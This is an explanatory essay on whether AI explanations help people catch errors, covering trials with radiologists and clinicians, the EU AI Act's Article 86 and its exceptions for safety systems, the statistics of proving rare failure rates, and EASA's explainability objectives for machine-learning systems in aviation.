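*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that seems to show a clear benefit from explanations. In it, 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases with scans, some alone and others with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

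| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the model's main diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

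Step-by-step reasoning beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points, though the true difference could be from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, which radiologists followed much too readily. They followed wrong advice about equally often with the reasoning and with the bare diagnosis.

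Part of the benefit probably came from the advice itself, which was more often correct when the model reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But the advantage was not significant in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out cases in which the format could have mattered, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning helped beyond making the advice more accurate.

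### When people do catch mistakes

People are better at overseeing a machine when they can do the task well themselves. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and a machine that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the machine. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the machine, which is less than if they had accepted all its answers. Someone who can barely do the task has little basis for deciding when to disagree. A bank that wants its staff to really check a machine's loan decisions therefore needs people who can assess an application without a score.

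The explanation also has to be easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to verify, for example by highlighting the route. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

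"The missed payment cost her 3 points" passes this test because the reviewer can compare the entry with a bank statement. "Her address contributed −2 points against the average applicant" fails because the reviewer would have to understand the baseline and the formula to find an error. Even a reason that is easy to check can mislead. If a language model rejects an applicant because of her religion but cites her debts, the reviewer can easily confirm the debts and will be wrongly reassured.

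Forming a view before seeing the machine's answer can also help. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who first made their own judgement were less likely to follow bad recommendations. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a system that gave advice only when it disagreed with the person's initial answer. When the person was right and the system was wrong, 84% of people kept their answer. But 41% kept a wrong answer when the system was right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who received the advice in the usual way.

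These results suggest that judging first makes people more independent, which is useful mainly when the machine's mistakes are the greater danger. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, on average, between the two orders. Their 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw an AI system's analysis before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% without AI.

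The trial also showed that a second opinion can be less independent when the system receives the clinician's answer first. In a sample of 29 cases where this happened, the system repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the system answered first, all three matched in 3% of cases. Human and machine should therefore each record an answer before either has access to the other's.

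Feedback may matter as much as the order. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 review. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31 standard deviations). When people also got feedback, the pair seemed to do better than either alone (+0.3), but the uncertainty range included zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal's participants learned the right answer after every question, yet explanations did not help them.

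Many people who check machines rarely get prompt feedback on whether the machine was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy when they learned the correct answers promptly, but notes that such feedback may be uncommon outside the laboratory. Loan refusals are an especially bad case because the bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

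### Would a confidence level or a warning work better?

A machine can also show the checker how likely its answer is to be right. This confidence level is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The checker can read it in a moment, and she can use it to decide where to spend her time. Bansal's study supports showing it, since confidence alone helped people as much as confidence with an explanation. Neural networks' confidence is often poorly calibrated, so developers may have to correct it first, as Bansal and colleagues did.

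In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI system more often when the certainty shown was high. The type of explanation, including one designed to explain the uncertainty, made no difference to how often they accepted wrong advice. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing confidence, like showing explanations, made no significant difference across experiments. Confidence scores are easier to provide than explanations, but the evidence does not establish that they help much.

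*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more ambitious version in 2026. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the system's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors were in effect getting second opinions. That may explain the improvement, because a model's own confidence rating would not help doctors catch errors it made with high confidence.

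A warning that an input is unfamiliar deals with some of those cases. The system compares the new case with the model's training data and alerts the checker if they differ too much, for example if a medical model trained on adults receives a child's scan. The checker can then set the prediction aside without having to find a flaw in it. Such a warning would probably not have helped against a model like Jabbour's, because an 85-year-old is not an unfamiliar input for a model that has learned a false rule about patients over 80. Warnings also have to be rare enough for people to keep taking them seriously, which is why TCAS II has its 900-foot cut-off.

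### Were the explanations just badly designed?

Defenders of explanations can reply that the ones tested in these experiments were bad. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* gives them good evidence. It compared an unexplained model with one whose heatmaps marked the relevant parts of an image. The heatmaps improved accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and by 4.7 points for radiologists looking for lung lesions.

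Bansal and colleagues tested the objection directly. People in their pilot study had asked for better explanations, so in the main study a human selected the phrases to highlight in some of the reviews. On the beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw these highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. But participants who saw the human-selected highlights were not significantly more accurate than those who saw the automatic ones. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, although a comparison of such broad types could miss an unusually good design.

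Whether an explanation helps therefore depends only partly on its design. The factory heatmaps may have worked because they showed a skilled inspector where to look, and she could then see for herself whether there was a defect. A heatmap used this way saves the inspector time even if it explains the model poorly. Image explanations are less useful when the highlighted area doesn't settle the question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last improvement was not statistically significant.

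### A reviewer with days

Someone reviewing a loan refusal can meet most of the conditions under which people catch errors. She can read the applicant's file and letter and write down her own assessment before she sees the score. She can then check each claim in the explanation against a document. If the bank sends a sample of her decisions to a second reviewer, she also gets some of the feedback that loan refusals otherwise lack.

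An explanation is worth giving to a reviewer who works like this, but mainly as a guide to what she should check. The experiments do not show how well this would work over several days, since the clinicians in Everett's trial took only about 11 minutes per case. They do suggest that if the bank gives her a few minutes, the score and a persuasive paragraph, she will probably agree with the machine more often, including when it is wrong.

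### An operator with seconds

A pilot or driver often has no time to check an explanation. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer's trial averaged 189 words, which take about 45 seconds to read, while TCAS II tells pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Even a much shorter explanation would not help a driver who had to look away from the road to check it.

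Explanations are more useful to operators before and after an event than during it. Pilots can use them in training to learn which situations the system handles badly, and investigators can use them after an incident. During the event, a simple signal that the system is unsure or outside its operating conditions is more promising than an explanation, provided the operator has practised what to do next. This is an inference from slower tasks. Even in Bansal's study, where participants spent only about 17 seconds on each review, the task was less urgent than avoiding a collision.

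An operator's override is a kind of challenge to the machine's decision, but it protects people only if she can recognise an error and act in time. If she cannot, designers should not count her as a safeguard, however good the system's explanations are, and they have to show that the system is safe without her.

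## What changes when the decision concerns safety?

When no operator can correct a machine in time, the people at risk depend on what engineers and regulators did before anyone switched it on. EU law partly reflects this, since Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation to loan applicants but not to people whose safety depends on a traffic light or a power grid.

### What Article 86 leaves out

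Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in point 2, which are the safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret point 2 narrowly. A safety component must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a national government has designated as critical. Software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges both qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives more examples from the draft, including AI pressure sensors in water systems and software that looks for anomalies in a power grid.

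Software that only makes infrastructure cheaper or more efficient, for example by forecasting electricity demand, is not high-risk under point 2. Article 86 therefore gives an electricity customer no right to an explanation of such software, and the exception removes that right for software that protects the grid. She could use Article 86 only against a different kind of system, such as one her supplier uses to assess her creditworthiness.

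One of the Commission's examples is a traffic control system that can give some road users priority over others. Suppose it favours buses and gives pedestrians too little time for a man with a walking frame to cross. His complaint resembles the loan applicant's, because the system regularly treats him worse than other people. But Article 86 gives him no right to an explanation, because the same software also prevents collisions.

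AI in regulated products is outside Article 86 too. The Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of products such as medical devices, cableways and aircraft, but Annex III does not list these systems. If a medical device misreads a patient's scan, the patient has no right under Article 86 unless the device also has a use that Annex III lists.

### Why legislators may have drawn the line there

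The Commission's original 2021 proposal included no right to an explanation. As AlgoSoc recounts, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to minimise wrong decisions, and thought the Act's record-keeping rules would help people seek redress under other laws. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the right. Its version, published on EUR-Lex, covered every high-risk system, including those in infrastructure, and also entitled people to an explanation of the input data. The final Act limits the right to systems listed in Annex III, excluding those under point 2 (critical infrastructure), and no longer mentions input data.

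Negotiators drew little attention to these changes. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) lists twelve political issues for the last round of talks, and the right to an explanation is not among them. The summary in the Council's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) does not mention it either. The Act's preamble says that the right concerns "certain high-risk AI systems" but does not explain why it concerns only those.

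The preamble does say that infrastructure systems count as high-risk because their failure could endanger the lives and health of many people at once and disrupt ordinary life. This suggests one reason for the exception. A component that closes a valve makes no decision about a particular person, so legislators may have thought there was nothing to explain to anyone. Security is another possible reason, because describing a grid's protections could help an attacker. Governments are careful with such information. Under the Commission's draft, an operator need not tell even its AI supplier that the state has designated the operator as critical. A 2026 draft from the Council of the EU also kept infrastructure systems outside the supervision of the EU's central AI Office.

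Neither reason fully justifies the exception. The first does not apply to the man with the walking frame. The second supports withholding some details, but a court could decide which ones, as courts already do when a credit bureau claims a trade secret.

### What the GDPR still offers

GDPR rights apply only when personal data is involved. AlgoSoc gives anonymised GPS data as an example of what Article 22 does not cover. Software that measures only the voltage of a power line is not covered either. A driverless car's cameras, however, record identifiable people, so a pedestrian could ask the company for its recordings of her if it can tell which ones show her.

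It is much less certain that a car's failure to brake is an automated decision about her under Article 22. Even if a court accepted this, the right to human intervention would not help her after the collision. She could also complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can do this without proving damage. The authority considers such complaints in its investigations, but the Act does not require it to explain to her what the car did.

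### People whom nobody can name in advance

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and an offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output at almost the same time. Britain's grid frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Automatic relays then cut off about 1.1 million customers, including Newcastle Airport, to prevent a wider blackout. All of them had power again within about 45 minutes. The relays follow fixed rules, so the AI Act would not count them as AI, but an AI system used for the same purpose would raise the same difficulty.

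A bank that refuses a loan knows whom to notify. The network operators knew which districts their relays could disconnect, but not when this would happen or who would be in a lift or on an operating table at the time, so they could have given only general notice. People at special risk are easier to identify. British energy companies keep a register of customers who need extra help, such as those who rely on medical equipment at home, and a hospital or an airport can argue in advance about which circuit it should be on. Both allow those affected to present their circumstances before the decision, when doing so can still affect it.

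Philosophers disagree about what we owe people who will be harmed but can't yet be identified. Suppose a system exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Beforehand, each of them can complain only about a tiny risk, yet about ten of them will die. T. M. Scanlon argued that moral rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Working from his theory, Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know somebody will suffer the harm, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody can yet say who it is. Johann Frick argued in 2015 that each person's complaint depends on the risk they face beforehand, so a system that improves everyone's prospects can be acceptable even though it will kill somebody.

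Developers have a much heavier burden on Reibetanz's view than on Frick's, because they would have to justify the system to the ten people it will kill. On Frick's view, they must still show that the risk to each person is one in a million and that the system improves everyone's prospects, not just the average. They need not know anyone's name on either view, but someone has to represent the people at risk while the design can still change.

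### Harm that no appeal can undo

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can later approve it and compensate the applicant for the delay. Appeals cannot correct an error that kills someone in a collision, however many families appeal and however good the procedure is.

When a decision about an individual could cause harm that is hard to reverse, the law can require a hearing before the decision takes effect, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* does before the state stops welfare payments. Safety regulation applies the same idea to a whole system. An aviation regulator cannot hear every future passenger, so it examines the case for and against the system before the first flight.

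Irreversible harm also changes what counts as a wrong decision. Suppose that a car's emergency stop always prevents a collision with a pedestrian, and that a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 1,000. Close to that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops will turn out to be unnecessary, even though braking was the correct decision each time. A passenger who hurts her neck in one of these stops therefore cannot prove the decision wrong just by showing that the road was clear. She would have to show that the car's estimate of the chance was wrong or that its designers chose the wrong threshold, and either would require evidence about the design.

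### Decisions in milliseconds

An airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether a collision is serious enough to inflate the bag. Nobody can read an explanation or object to it in that time. Investigators can explain the event afterwards only if the car stored its sensor readings. Unlike a loan applicant's file, which is kept by default, these readings are lost unless a designer decided to keep them.

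Who made the decision also matters. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that an explanation under the GDPR should set out the system's logic, while one under Article 86 should give a person's reasons for relying on its output. With an airbag, the manufacturer made the choice to rely on the system years before the collision, when it set the thresholds, and the regulator accepted it. Even if Article 86 applied to cars, people would be asking the deployer about the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", when the manufacturer and the regulator are the ones who could answer.

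The recipients of explanations also change. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) describes the explainability rules in the Commission's proposal as "compliance-oriented". They were meant to help the person supervising a system interpret its output, and to document the system's general logic in a technical file that shows compliance before the system goes on sale. This suits safety systems quite well, because a certification engineer can find a fault in a threshold that a passenger with the same file very probably could not. But the passenger then depends on an engineer she has never met and a file she will probably never see.

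### Who has to prove what, and when?

Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error, while developers and institutions have to show that their model is reliable. Both burdens exist for a credit score, but safety regulation allows a system to be used only if its developers have shown that the model is reliable.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, therefore, a loan refusal will usually stand, but an aircraft whose autopilot is in doubt should stay on the ground. This protects future passengers without their having to do anything, which is better protection than most refused borrowers get. The difference will shrink when the AI Act's technical requirements start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, because providers will then have to assess those systems in advance too.

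Requiring proof before approving a system can also lead to deaths. If an automatic braking system would prevent 100 deaths a year and the regulator spends two more years collecting evidence, about 200 people will die whom the system would have saved. Nobody can identify these people either, so their families will never know they had grounds for a complaint.

### How many hours prove that a system is safe?

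The bank can check a single refusal against the applicant's file, but a developer has to support a claim about a rate, such as "this system fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours", which no single flight can confirm.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

The developer wants a test long enough that a system whose failure rate equals the limit, λ per hour, would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. For a test of T hours, e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and the test must last about 3/λ hours. If the limit is one failure per 10 million hours, the system must run for about 30 million hours without a failure.

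| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Time for one system running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 systems running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach 30 million hours. If one failure occurred, the number of hours needed would rise to about 47 million. The hours count only if the conditions resemble those of later use and the software stays the same. After a substantial update, the developer has to argue that the old hours are still relevant or start again.

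Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates before a system enters service. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers in America, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

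It is hard for victims to prove from an accident alone that a system missed its safety target. A system that exactly meets a target of one failure in 10 million hours will still fail three times, on average, in 30 million hours of use. A widow who proves that the system failed on her husband's flight has therefore not shown that it missed its target, whereas the loan applicant needed to show only one false entry.

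The widow's best evidence is an explanation of the cause. If investigators find that the software misreads height whenever two particular sensors disagree, they have shown that it will fail again in the same conditions, and perhaps that the developer's safety argument was wrong from the start. A detailed explanation of a single event is more valuable here than in lending because counting failures reveals little.

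### Can proven reliability replace an explanation?

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often should not require anyone to understand how an AI system works if it has an excellent record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood. Careful trials justified these treatments, and London wanted AI systems to be justified the same way, with each one validated for a specific task.

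Medicine also has many examples of convincing explanations that turned out to be dangerous. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended opaque systems more generally, arguing that a doctor can be justified in trusting an output if it comes from a reliable process. Signs of reliability are that developers have verified the software, its results hold up when conditions vary, it has a good history of use, and experts have assessed it. Durán and Jongsma add that reliability justifies believing the output but not necessarily acting on it, because that decision also depends on the patient's values.

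Critics reply that a good test record covers only the conditions tested. Huang and Grote explain that a model's error rate on test data reliably predicts its error rate in use if the test set is large enough and the new cases come from the same distribution. But conditions change, and models rely on patterns in the data that may not hold elsewhere. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The models did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Explanation methods suggested that the models had relied partly on text markers and other features near the edges of the images.

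That study gives some support to both sides. The explanations helped to show what had gone wrong, but testing at another hospital was enough to reveal that there was a problem. Huang and Grote mention the view that explanations are best understood as a sanity check, and that cleaner data and warnings about unfamiliar inputs deal with such failures more efficiently.

Much of the dispute depends on how rare the failures are. If a diagnostic system is wrong in 5% of cases, testing it on 1,000 patients will estimate that rate to within about one and a half percentage points, and London's position is convincing. But if an aircraft system fails whenever a certain combination of ice and sensor faults occurs, about once in a million hours, a 300,000-hour test would have a 74% chance of missing the problem, while an engineer who understood how the system used its sensors might find it in an afternoon.

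Developers can reduce the testing they need by adding a backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. Together they fail dangerously once in 10 million hours, and the developer can support the two figures separately, the first with about 30,000 failure-free hours and the second with about 3,000 successful interventions. But this works only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If 1% of the main system's failures come from fog that also blinds the backup, the pair will fail about once in a million hours, ten times too often. To rule out shared causes like this, someone has to know what each system relies on.

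So for the rarest and worst failures, proven reliability cannot replace an explanation, because nobody can prove the reliability without one. That explanation is a general account, for engineers and regulators, of how the system works. London's argument still holds against a rule that would keep a well-tested diagnostic system from patients merely because no method can show why it flagged a particular scan.

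### Triage and child protection

Some decisions about a particular person can also be fatal. Suppose software in an emergency department ranks patients by urgency and ranks a man with an unusual kind of heart attack too low. Like the loan applicant, he is known to the institution and can speak for himself, but an appeal next week would come too late to help him.

The AI Act lists emergency triage and ambulance dispatch under essential services in Annex III, so Article 86 applies to them even though it excludes traffic lights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the practical reach of this right to an explanation to the postponed timetable for high-risk systems. If so, patients cannot rely on it until December 2027. An explanation would help the man or his family with a later complaint, but while he is in the waiting room he needs someone to assess him again, not just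 read the first assessment.

Such a review can be quick. If 200 patients arrive in a day and one in ten asks for a five-minute review, the reviews take 100 minutes of a nurse's time. The hospital should ask for much less evidence than a bank would, because a patient could die while it waits for proof. Hospitals in England have been introducing something similar since 2024 under Martha's Rule, which lets patients and relatives ask a separate team for an urgent review if they fear that a condition is getting worse. Moving one patient up the queue delays somebody else, so the reviewer also has to consider patients who have not complained.

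Individual reviews would not catch every fault. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the software ranked Black patients too low. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient could have received an accurate explanation of her score without noticing the fault, which was visible only across thousands of patients. Triage therefore needs both a check of the whole system before use and a quick review for patients in the waiting room.

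A further difficulty in child protection is that the person at risk usually cannot appeal. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. It predicts what the agency will do, not what will happen to the child, so a family that the agency has treated too harshly in the past may score higher.

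If the score is too high, the parents face an investigation and may lose their child. They have a strong claim to know why, to correct false records and to have a hearing. If the score is too low, a child may stay in danger, and nobody appeals, because the parents have no reason to and the child may be too young. Even a good appeals process would therefore correct only the scores that are too high, and an agency that judged its system by successful appeals would gradually learn to investigate less. The agency can find the scores that are too low only by checking a sample of the reports it set aside and by examining every serious injury that follows such a report.

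Staff are another safeguard, because they have time to think when deciding whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that when a technical fault gave Allegheny's staff some wrong scores, the staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They could consult the caller's account and the family's records, but a driver with two seconds to react has no time to consult other evidence.

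### What becomes of each duty

The table pairs each duty owed to the loan applicant with its nearest equivalent for a system such as an autopilot or a grid controller. Both columns apply to triage and child protection.

| Duty to the loan applicant | Safety counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that a system made the decision | Tell the public before use, and warn groups at special risk | Changed in form |
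| Explain her own result | Record sensor data, so that investigators can explain an accident | Changed in form |
| Explain how the system works in general | Give regulators a technical file and train operators | Changed in form, because the recipient differs |
| Justify the system as a whole | Show that it is safe before use | Carried over, with a stricter standard |
| Tell her how to get a different result next time | None, since people at risk can at most avoid the system | Lost |
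| Let her state facts that the system ignored | Hear objections and register special needs before use | Changed in form |
| Have a person review the decision on request | Have experts review the design beforehand | Changed in form, and lost for the single decision |
| Reverse a wrong decision | Compensate victims or their families | Lost where the harm is irreversible |
| Correct the same error for everyone else | Repair, restrict or withdraw every copy of the system | Carried over |

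## What must be explainable in aircraft, medicine, vehicles and infrastructure?

Safety regulators mostly want explanations for experts, such as the engineers who build a system, the officials who approve it and the investigators who examine its failures. Aviation has the most detailed scheme. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, set it out in a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper is non-binding guidance for manufacturers on what EASA expects to ask of systems that assist people or work alongside them.

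EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It separates two audiences, neither of which includes passengers. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to know in depth how the model works. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need information they can use as they work.

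### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA tried out its guidance on cases including a visual landing system it studied with the company Daedalean. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a similar system, in which a neural network finds the runway in images from an onboard camera, works out where the aircraft is relative to it, and shows the pilot the result.

Under objective EXP-01, the manufacturer lists everyone other than end users who will need an explanation at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles and expertise. The list would include the engineer who trains the network, the official who assesses it, and an investigator who may have to examine a crash ten years later.

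EXP-02 covers what each of them needs to have explained. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. An engineer might want to know whether the network recognises a runway by its edges and markings or by the lights beside it, which a small airfield may not have. The network might also do worse on concrete runways than on asphalt ones because most of its training pictures showed asphalt.

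The manufacturer must then identify and document its explanation methods (EXP-03). Some are global and explain the network as a whole, for example by generating the images to which a part of it reacts most strongly. Others are local and explain a single output. These include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a result, and local approximations, which work on the same principle as LIME. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects research to produce better ones. This caution is justified, since Bilodeau and colleagues found no attribution method that was reliable on images. But EXP-03 sets no accuracy standard for the methods, so much depends on how critically the certifier reads the documents.

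The next five objectives concern the system in flight. The system must indicate how confident it is in each output, based on measurements or on a calculation of its uncertainty (EXP-04). It must also check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution (EXP-05). A range check would detect that the sun is lower than in any training picture. A distribution check could also detect an unusual combination, such as a low sun over a wet runway surrounded by snow, even if each of these was common in the training pictures.

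EXP-06 requires a check that the outputs stay within the expected performance limits. For example, if the runway seems to jump 200 metres sideways between two pictures, something is wrong. The system must also detect when its confidence falls below the level set for operation (EXP-07), and the results of all these checks belong in the recorded data (EXP-08).

These checks don't explain why the network placed the runway where it did, but during a landing they are probably more useful than an explanation. A pilot who learns that the network's confidence is too low can look out of the window or abandon the approach. The checks are weakest when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence on an ordinary-looking image.

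EXP-09 requires a record of the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and a way to retrieve it. An airline can use the record to see how its crews work with the system. The manufacturer can use it to check whether conditions are drifting away from the training data, perhaps because airports are replacing their lights.

Accident investigators need the most information. For them, EASA wants the record to show the sequence of inputs and outputs and any point where cooperation between the crew and the system broke down, which may require recording voices or images of the workstation. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system begins to operate. The memory must survive a crash and keep its contents without power, and the manufacturer must supply the tools to make the data readable.

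### Why assurance of learning comes first

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition of explainability, which it considers "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance. Learning assurance means the planned steps developers take to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, works on new data and copes with disturbances.

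Models need a separate kind of assurance because of the way they learn. With conventional aviation software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a 2026 paper on aviation certification, explains that this fails for neural networks because their behaviour comes from training and from weights that no requirements document specifies. The paper also suggests that a network does not reliably give the same output for the same input. That is misleading for a network with fixed weights, since its output will normally be the same each time. The difficulty is that nobody can trace that output to a requirement.

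The evidence therefore has to come from the data and the tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's "W-shaped" process, which adds phases for training and verifying the model to the traditional V-shaped process. In the V, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Under the W-shaped process, developers must also show that the model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, and quantify how much worse it might perform on new data than in tests.

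Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple bound of this kind. Suppose a developer tests a finished network on n pictures, drawn independently from the same conditions as later flights. Then, with a confidence of 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 100,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.4 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of at most about 1.4%. The bound no longer holds if flights include conditions that the test pictures lacked, which is why the input check in EXP-05 is important.

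Suppose instead that nobody has tested the network, and a saliency map shows that it relied on the runway's edges in one picture. Even if the map is accurate, the network could fail on the next picture. Once tests have shown that the network performs well, the map can help answer the narrower question of whether it does so for reasons that will hold at other airports. An untested system that gives a pilot clear explanations may be worse than one that gives none, because experiments have found that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

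Explanations also support learning assurance. EASA concedes that its development process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network, and expects explanation methods to help. Tests and explanations can reveal different errors, so relying on both is not circular.

EASA does not yet accept either kind of evidence as enough for the most dangerous functions. In aviation, each item has a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will at first exclude levels A and B for models trained on labelled examples, and will accept models trained without labels only at level D. If an error by the landing network could cause a crash by itself, the manufacturer could not get approval, however well it explained the network.

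### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover people who use the system in operation. The explanation they need depends on how much of the work the system does. EASA sees no need for new explanations when a system only improves what pilots can see, for example by pointing out other aircraft. If a system recommends an airport to divert to, the crew need reasons because they have to decide whether to accept it. A fully autonomous flight has no end user to receive an explanation during the flight.

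Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. A pilot considering a diversion might need to know which weather report the system used and how it weighed fuel against risk. Many refusal letters from banks would fail this test, because a reason such as "length of residence" does not help an applicant judge whether the refusal was right.

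EASA also wants designers to match explanations to the time available (EXP-15). A system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. But EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical, so pilots have to rely on what it calls "latent explainability", their understanding of the system from training. This is consistent with the experiments on human checkers.

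The guidance is less convincing about trust. EASA expects users who trust a system to accept less detail and sceptical users to want more, and it lists building trust among the purposes of explanation. But users who trust a system too much most need a reason to check it. EXP-17 requires each explanation to be valid, yet Issue 02 suggests no way to show this. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

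### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for rules, on 10 November 2025. The AI Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law, but that law must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA drafted the proposal in response. EASA had decided in its terms of reference to base the rulemaking on Issue 02.

The proposal keeps the main features of the concept paper. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, quotes EASA as saying that operators must understand a system's limits so that they can intervene safely, and that organisations must keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and does not allow certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers may update a model only through a controlled and documented process. Investigators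 can therefore examine the version that was on board when an error occurred, which might no longer exist if the model kept changing.

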